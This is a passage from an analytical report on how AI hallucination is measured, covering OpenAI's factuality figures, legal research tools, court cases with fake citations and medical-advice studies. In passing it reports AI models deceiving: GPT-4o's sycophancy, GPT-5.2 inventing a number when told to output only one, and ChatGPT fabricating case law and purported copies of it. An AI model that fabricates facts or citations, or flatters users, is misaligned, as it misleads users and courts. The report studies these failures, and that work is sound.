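If the true rates are 10% for an old model and 3% for a new one, with f at 2% and m at 20% (all invented figures), the measured rates are 9.8% and 4.3%, so a true cut of 70% looks like 56%. A grader with the same error rates for both models therefore makes the gain look smaller. Grading errors can exaggerate the gain only if the grader is more lenient with the new model, for example because that model's mistakes are subtler or because the grader makes the same factual mistakes. On LongFact and FActScore, the grader could instead have been more lenient with the old model, since o3 graded its own answers as well as its successor's.

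Despite its title, OpenAI's chart "Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic" reports a test in which the models answered prompts modelled on earlier conversations, not live requests from users. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that the results in its system cards come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise.

Prompts like these reflect the mix of tasks far better than a quiz does, because each task is weighted by how often it comes up in real use. But they can't show how a new model changes what people ask, and they only partly reproduce the product around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the difficulty of faithfully reconstructing users' contexts among the limits of a similar replay. ChatGPT's error rate in real use in August 2025 also depended on how often the router chose each model, so neither 4.5% nor 9.6% was the rate for ChatGPT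 as a whole.

### What happened to the measure after GPT-5

OpenAI kept using the representative prompts for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. From March 2026, it mostly reported results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error.

| Release | Prompts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | ChatGPT queries | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 30% fewer responses with errors |
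| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | User-flagged | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | User-flagged | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, errors in 3% fewer responses |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | High-stakes | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | User-flagged | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer false claims |
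| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | User-flagged | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | High-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Over 60% lower error rate |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | User-flagged, and factuality-heavy | GPT-5.5 Instant | Roughly 30% lower on each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | All three sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | Roughly 60% lower on each |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors |

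These cuts cannot be multiplied together to estimate the total gain since GPT-5, because they were measured with different prompts, baselines and units.

Even OpenAI's own two descriptions of GPT-5.2 differ in tone. The 30% figure comes from the launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, and applies with a search tool and the highest available reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. A secondary source, AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, may reconcile the two. It puts the share of responses with a major error at 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If those figures are right, GPT-5.1 made major errors more often than GPT-5, and part of the 30% improvement only reversed that increase.

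The same article gives GPT-5 Thinking a claim-level rate of 1.1%. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported rates of 4.5% for claims and 4.8% for responses for gpt-5-thinking. If these figures are comparable, the claim-level rate would have fallen by three-quarters while the response-level rate rose by half, for nominally the same model. The most plausible cause is a change in the prompts, the grader or the way claims were counted, though OpenAI also updates its models after release.

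OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions. On HalluHard's legal questions, the same model with search had a rate of 35.6%, at least 35 times as high. A law firm could quote either figure accurately, but HalluHard's prompts are harder and its grader is stricter.

The March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking had no hallucination test among its safety evaluations. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

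With GPT-5.5, the gap between the improvement per claim (23%) and per response (3%) became very wide. OpenAI explains that the model makes more claims per response than GPT-5.4, which offset most of the improvement. But OpenAI's wording is awkward. If claims were 23% more likely to be correct, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts can have been correct, since the new share can't exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false. If so, and if errors are independent, roughly a quarter more claims per response would produce the 3% figure.

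OpenAI also checked GPT-5.5 for deceptive behaviour on representative ChatGPT prompts, and the rate of "fabricated facts" seemed to rise. It suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. The evidence on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was therefore mixed. The model made fewer false claims where users had complained, but it may have invented more facts in ordinary conversations, and it did poorly on AA-Omniscience's measure of wrong answers.

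### High-stakes prompts and flagged conversations

GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on "especially challenging" flagged conversations. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* repeated both figures and warned that people may trust a more accurate model too much.

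Neither figure is an estimate for everyday use, and the everyday figure needn't fall between them, because most conversations belong to neither set. The phrase "fewer hallucinated claims" could also refer to a count rather than a rate. OpenAI advertises the new model's answers as tighter. If they contained 20% fewer claims (an invented figure), then with 52.5% fewer false claims, the share of claims that are false would fall by only 41%.

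In one example from OpenAI's announcement, a user uploads algebra that contains a mistake and asks whether it looks okay. Both models first approve the work, then find that the solution fails when substituted back into the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that no solution exists, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the faulty step and solves the equation. A measure that counts responses containing an error would count both, although only GPT-5.5 Instant helped the user.

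### Selection on past failure

A test built from flagged conversations can make another model look better than the one whose conversations were flagged, even when it isn't. If two models each err on 10% of prompts, randomly and independently, the second will appear to make 90% fewer errors on a test made up of prompts the first one got wrong.

Letting the first model try the collected prompts again removes only part of the false improvement. If its errors were purely random, it would also fail on 10% and the false improvement would disappear, but real errors are partly repeatable. Suppose half of each model's errors fall on prompts it always gets wrong, the other half are random, and the prompts one model always gets wrong are unrelated to those the other always gets wrong. On its second attempt, the first model would fail on about 53% of the collected prompts and the second model still on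 10%, a false improvement of 81%. If the prompts they always get wrong were the same, both models would fail on 53% and the comparison would be fair.

It also matters whose failures the tester collected. Prompts that defeated some third, older model don't obviously favour either of two newer ones.

OpenAI says its flagged set consists of conversations in which users of its "prior models" flagged factual errors, with identifying details removed. It doesn't specify which models these were, how many conversations the set contains, whether anyone confirmed that the flagged statements were false, or whether it also trained on these conversations. It does note that its comparison values come from recent versions of the older models, which suggests that those models generated new answers to the prompts. Users flag only the errors they notice, so the set is likely to under-represent convincing errors,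 which probably do the most damage, and rerunning the prompts can't fix this.

Some of OpenAI's later results help to gauge the size of the bias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) split the flagged test into two measures: whether a model makes any error, and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Selection on past failure would produce this pattern, since old errors disappear and new ones take their place, but so would training on the flagged errors. In either case, the first measure is more relevant to a user who cares about general accuracy.

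A month later OpenAI updated the versions of Sol and the smaller Luna that run in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on three sets of prompts. The first represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second is the flagged set, and the third consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If selection on past failure had greatly inflated the flagged figures, hallucinations should have fallen more on the flagged set than on the fact-heavy one. Instead, they fell by roughly 30% on both sets for Luna and roughly 60% on both for Sol. This is the best evidence that the flagged set is a reasonable test, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI rounded the figures and chose all three sets to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate.

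Luna's results also show why relying on a single headline number is risky. The "over 60%" figure is right for difficult medical questions but twice the correct figure for the other two sets. Relying on one number would have made no difference for Sol. OpenAI cautions that the error rates on all three sets do not reflect how common errors are in ChatGPT.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship, tests hallucination only on flagged conversations, again using both measures. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on each, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI expects the absolute error rates to be much higher than those in real use. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI acknowledges the selection effect for a different test, in which attackers try to talk a model out of its safeguards. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower on that test, which OpenAI says is expected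 because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models.

### Three comparisons with live traffic

OpenAI has sometimes published offline and live results together, though for behaviours other than hallucination. The clearest case is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. For GPT-5, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training.

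OpenAI then tested the models offline on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply. The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a 64% reduction. In early A/B tests, which give some users the new model while others keep the old one, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, slightly more than the score fell in the offline test.

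This is a success for offline testing, because training on a score can raise that score without changing the model's behavior much elsewhere. But the close match may be partly luck. The offline figure is an average score on provocative messages, while the live figure is a frequency in ordinary traffic, and OpenAI called the live figures preliminary. Improvements in sycophancy may also carry over to real use more easily than improvements in factual accuracy. Training can change a manner of answering across all topics at once, whereas avoiding a false statement often requires information specific to the question.

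Deception is closer to hallucination, since OpenAI's definition includes fabricated facts and citations as well as false reports about what a model has done. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured it in live A/B traffic and in several controlled tests:

| Share of responses with deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic before release | 7.7% | 1.6% | −79% |
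| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% | −54% |
| Questions that need a broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% | −3% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% | +45% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% | +159% |

The last three rows alone suggest that GPT-5.2 would be no better in use, or worse. Requests about missing images are presumably rare in ChatGPT, so even a very bad result on them would have little effect on the overall rate. OpenAI also found that the strict format caused part of the problem. When told to output only a number, the model followed the instruction and made one up. Of the four controlled tests, the prompts based on past failures best predicted the live result, but they showed a smaller gain. Most of the live gain reversed an earlier rise in the rate, since GPT-5.2's live rate was only slightly below GPT-5's.

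A decline on an offline test can also fail to appear in real use. In August 2026, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's rules in 9.9% of its replies in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the test may have exaggerated the problem. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, so an online experiment of ordinary size could miss even a threefold increase in replies that break the rules in them.

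## Legal research tools and false citations in court

OpenAI can compare its own tests with its live traffic. In law, university researchers have tested the research tools, while evidence from real use comes from judges, who have described some of the errors that reached their courts.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, launched AI research tools between October 2023 and January 2024. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies the model with real legal documents from the company's database and should make it less likely to invent any. A Thomson Reuters executive said the technique cut hallucinations in Westlaw, the company's main research service, "to nearly zero". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

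### The Stanford test of the 2024 tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote both claims and test them on 202 questions. The group, mostly at Stanford University, publicly registered the questions before running them, so it could not keep only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. For example, one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

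The researchers marked every response by hand. They called a response accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. They called it a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Another marker, who saw only the written rules, relabelled 48 responses and agreed with the first label 85.4% of the time.

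The tools answered between March and May 2024. The last column below follows from the other figures and leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 | ≈21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% | 350 | ≈44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19–20% | 62% | ≈17% | 175 | ≈45% |

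With 202 questions, chance could move the Lexis+ AI figure by about five percentage points either way and the Westlaw figure by six or seven. The gap between them is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

GPT-4 answered the same questions from memory and hallucinated on more than a third of them, more often than any of the three tools. Retrieval seems to have helped, but among questions that got a direct answer, neither Thomson Reuters tool was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Those two tools hallucinated on fewer questions largely because they answered fewer. The comparison also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention.

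Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's hallucination rate is higher partly because its answers are longer. If every word were equally likely to be wrong, about 26% of Lexis+ AI's answers would contain a hallucination at Westlaw's length, instead of 17%. By that rough calculation, length accounts for about half of the gap.

### How a real citation can be a hallucination

In the examples that Magesh and colleagues print, the tools mostly cite real cases but misreport them. Westlaw's tool described the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* as treating the collateral a lender recovers as a return of part of the loan money, when the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned that rule. Checking that the source exists would not reveal either mistake, just as it would not reveal the unsupported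 claims in HalluHard.

LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. This is a problem of construct validity, because a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will expect a cited case to support the argument.

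Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software omitted citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law, which would leave out the reference when a lawyer most needs to check it.

Reasoning errors, such as misreading a passage that the search had correctly found, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations but only 28% of Lexis+ AI's, where poor retrieval was the most common cause (47%). If a better model made no reasoning errors and nothing else changed, Westlaw's hallucination rate could fall from 33% to about 13% at best, and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to about 12%. The same improvement in the underlying model could therefore lower Westlaw's rate by about four times as many percentage points as Lexis+ AI's, although the real gains would be smaller because the causes overlap.

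### The vendors' reply

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of how-to guides and articles written for lawyers. Thomson Reuters objected in a statement to Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the product wasn't intended for researching primary law and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. That is a fair point about external validity, although the company had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. It then granted access, and LawNext (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate. LexisNexis also disputed the study's findings, but it advertised the finding that its tool gave accurate responses more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

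Magesh and colleagues don't present 17% or 33% as the rate lawyers would see in practice, because they chose challenging questions and only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. They add that what lawyers ask depends partly on how reliable lawyers think the tools are. Trick questions don't explain these rates, since the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers typically research.

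### What is known about newer tools

These rates are out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). The old figures still circulate as if they were current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says in the present tense that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

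We also cannot assume that the problem has gone away. LLRX quotes another legal blog, Legal AI World, complaining that the vendors answered the study with unpublished internal data. Newer general models with search still made many errors on the legal questions in HalluHard and in the study by Das and colleagues. Neither result is an estimate of the error rate of Protégé or CoCounsel, which have better databases and probably get easier questions.

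One court case, *United States v. Farris*, involves a newer product. In its April 2026 decision, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, much like the failures the Stanford group had found two years earlier. This is a single brief, so we can't estimate from it how often such errors occur.

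### What the court-case database records

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the largest source of field evidence in law discussed here. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, usually invented citations. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to track all false citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

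The database contained 206 cases on 10 July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that also analysed the downloadable file. Because the total can only rise, the rate of additions is more informative. The database grew by about four cases a day between the first two dates and about five a day between the last two. The tenfold growth in 15 months therefore reflects fairly steady additions more than acceleration, although Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them.

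The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases. People representing themselves filed the material in 885 of these (59%), and lawyers were involved in 587 (39%). Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

The database doesn't identify the tool in about four-fifths of the American lawyers' cases. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. Some users may not think they used an AI tool. guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understands that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

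Courts' responses range from a warning to suspension. Of the 587 cases involving American lawyers, Vaquill counts 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000, though these sums mix penalties with the other side's legal fees. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 in 2023 over at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had at first stood by the fakes and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Several courts in later cases said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers before them had been candid once the problem came to light.

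### Why the count is not a rate

The database has no denominator, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. It also contains only the errors that someone detected and a court then described. Let U be the number of filings prepared with AI, e the share that still contain a hallucination when they reach the court, and q the share of those that end up in the database. The number of cases is then

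C = U × e × q

If use grows fivefold while the error rate halves, the number of flawed filings rises 2.5 times. If detection also doubles, the database grows fivefold, and a reader who looks only at the count will conclude that AI has become much less reliable, even though its error rate has halved. The number of cases involving American lawyers grew about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If use grew fivefold, for example, that increase could equally reflect a halved error rate with a sixfold rise in detection or a tripled error rate with no change in detection.

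Surveys of AI use don't supply the missing denominator, because they count people rather than filings. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites one in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That share rose by only a fifth, but AI-assisted filings may have risen by more, since an associate who used to summarise an occasional email with AI and now drafts every brief with it counts once in both years.

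The detection rate for false citations is low but probably rising. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains why the database misses cases: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention many of those they do notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the databases that Charlotin can search. Judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for false citations, and software now helps them. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for comparing a filing with real court records.

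The count also depends on what the compiler includes. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 cases on 3 September 2026, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 eight weeks later. Charlotin's database had only 59 British cases in June.

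The same problem affects comparisons between tools. The database can't show whether specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, though they may well be. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggests they are. ChatGPT appears in more of the American lawyers' cases than all the legal products together, but lawyers may use it more. Hicks cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work. Lawyers may also be more willing to name one kind of tool than another when a judge asks.

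The mix of errors in the database also does not match the mix that the tools produce. In July 2026, when the database held about 1,800 cases, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reported that about 1,500 involved invented cases, about 750 involved misrepresented cases and about 500 involved false quotations, with some overlap. Invented cases are the easiest errors for an opponent to expose, so they are probably over-represented. If lawyers moved from ChatGPT to retrieval tools, invented cases would probably become rarer and the database might grow more slowly, even if misrepresented cases became more common.

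Measuring the rate of false citations in court filings would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings from several years. This would show how often false citations reach the courts, whatever the cause, but not how often any model produces them in real-world use, because most filings have passed through a person who could have corrected the errors.

### Whether people check less as tools improve

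Automation bias can cancel a model's gain, even if a careful lawyer becomes only slightly less careful. If the model makes half as many errors but the lawyer catches 90% of them instead of 95%, the same number get through as before. A lawyer who caught only 40% was already missing 60%, so with half as many errors, fewer would get through even if the lawyer stopped checking. Reduced checking therefore threatens the gains more in professions that check thoroughly.

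Checking less can also be a rational response to a better tool. Suppose that checking a citation takes $25 of a lawyer's time, that a false one costs her $3,000 if the court notices, and that courts notice one in ten. A false citation then costs her $300 on average, so checking pays only if more than about 8% of the tool's citations are false. If the tool gets 10% wrong, she checks everything and, if she is thorough, files no false citations. If it improves to 5%, she stops checking and files all the false ones. Apart from the $3,000, these figures are invented, and the calculation ignores her reputation, her client's interests and her professional duty to verify what she files. But it shows how a more accurate model could lead to more false citations in court.

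The direct evidence that people check less as AI systems become more accurate is more limited. Investor.bg, in a Bulgarian version of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a University of Pennsylvania study published in February 2026 on "cognitive surrender", which means accepting what an AI system produces whether or not it is true. The researchers found this more likely when people were short of time, faced a complex task or did not fully understand what they were asking. A lawyer with a deadline may meet all three conditions. But these conditions concern the person and the task, so the finding doesn't establish that greater accuracy makes people check less. The same story quotes the head of a company that helps people use AI tools, who considers a system that is mostly right and occasionally wrong the most dangerous kind. His argument is plausible, but it is an opinion from someone whose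 business benefits from the concern.

Court records show that lawyers have failed to check AI output before filing it, sometimes after a clear warning. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Large firms have also failed to check, including Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, which admitted about three dozen errors in an April 2026 apology to a federal judge, though it described some as clerical.

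These cases don't show whether the same lawyers checked more carefully when the tools were worse, and neither does the database, because it leaves out every lawyer who found the error in time. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give lawyers tools with different error rates, plant known errors in the output and count how many the lawyers caught.

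## Medical advice: a trial with the public and a field study in Nairobi clinics

Medical researchers have run controlled experiments on how people use a model's answers. In a University of Oxford study, members of the public did no better with the help of chatbots, even though the chatbots did well when tested alone. In Nairobi, however, clinicians made fewer errors with a tool that ran on GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study.

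### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Three doctors had prepared ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

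The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group used the chatbot GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. This was significantly worse than the control group, although the paper's abstract describes it as "no better than the control group". The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13, roughly the range of true values that fit the data), which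 implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases and participants in about 43%, with no significant difference between participants with and without a chatbot.

The scoring rule may explain part of the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong conditions cost nothing, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed four or five when they answered alone, they had an advantage that had nothing to do with medical knowledge. The question about what to do allowed only one answer, and there the gap was about 13 percentage points instead of 60. (The models were also weaker on that question, so they had less of a lead to lose.)

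### Where the right answers disappeared

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned, which shows at what stage the right answers were lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in the participant's final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

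The figure fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, often because the models didn't have all the facts. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

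An even larger loss came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. They did so in about 69% of conversations, but at most half as many final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34.0% were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants wrote down. Participants therefore did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

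As a rough estimate from these figures, if a model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and participants still repeated it only half the time, about 50% of final answers would include one, roughly the same as in the control group. To be clearly more useful than a search engine, the model would also have to suggest fewer wrong conditions or make the important one stand out.

The study therefore measures failed use as well as false statements, so its results are not hallucination rates. A model can correctly list migraine and brain haemorrhage as possible causes of a headache, but a user who settles on migraine may stay at home with a haemorrhage. Other failures were clearly model errors. In one conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

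### Could a test have predicted the result?

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests to see whether either would have revealed the problem. One used 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores exceeded participants' success rates at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of participants using it succeeded.

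The exam scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard, but this is weaker evidence against the benchmark. Only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered the bleed around the brain, so a single question could change a scenario's score by 10 to 17 percentage points. That much noise could hide a moderate correlation between exam scores and how well people did. Three models are also too few to show whether the one with the best exam results helps people most.

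In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it a scenario, told it to use everyday language and invent no symptoms, and let it consult each of the three models. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. The simulation reproduced about half of the fall from the models' 94.9% to the participants' 34.5%, so it was a better guide than the exam to how well participants did overall.

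In each scenario, the simulated patients' success rates only weakly predicted how often participants chose the right action, and were unrelated to how well participants named conditions. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

Simulated customers have similar weaknesses in tests of customer-service agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing customers with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers made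 agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. They were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

A test can also underrate a model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently a patient needs care. One of its rigid prompts required a single letter from A to D and allowed no clarifying questions. Five models averaged 63.6% in a constrained format and 70.1% in a more natural one. But this comparison doesn't show what a worried person would do with the answer.

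### How far the Oxford result still applies

The models were old by the time the study appeared in a journal. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and released a first version of the paper in April 2025. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026, six months after OpenAI launched GPT-5. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked more questions might draw out some of the symptoms that users leave out, but it wouldn't necessarily help them choose among its suggestions.

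The participants weren't ill, either. They earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms. A person in pain would probably try harder and could answer questions that the text didn't cover. The same is true of the control group, so this casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison between groups.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from a centre for the study of diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. The Oxford study supports this advice better for diagnosis than for triage, since participants chose the right action about as often with a chatbot as without one.

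### AI Consult, a second reader for clinicians

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, comments on the notes clinicians write during a visit, unlike the hospital tools that write notes.

In the first version, from February 2024, a clinician had to press a button and choose one of several prompts. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports how often this version hallucinated in the field. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%), mostly misread acronyms or drug names. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At least 65 of the harmful cases therefore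 contained no hallucination, and monitoring only for hallucinations would have missed them.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards, or the advice must have changed between the two reviews.

Penda rebuilt the tool for January 2025. GPT-4o now checked the notes automatically each time the clinician left a section, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell meant there was advice the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert was a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still made the decision.

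### Fewer errors, after a slow start

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to it. In the end, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

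The first month was an introductory period with some training, and active coaching began in March. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
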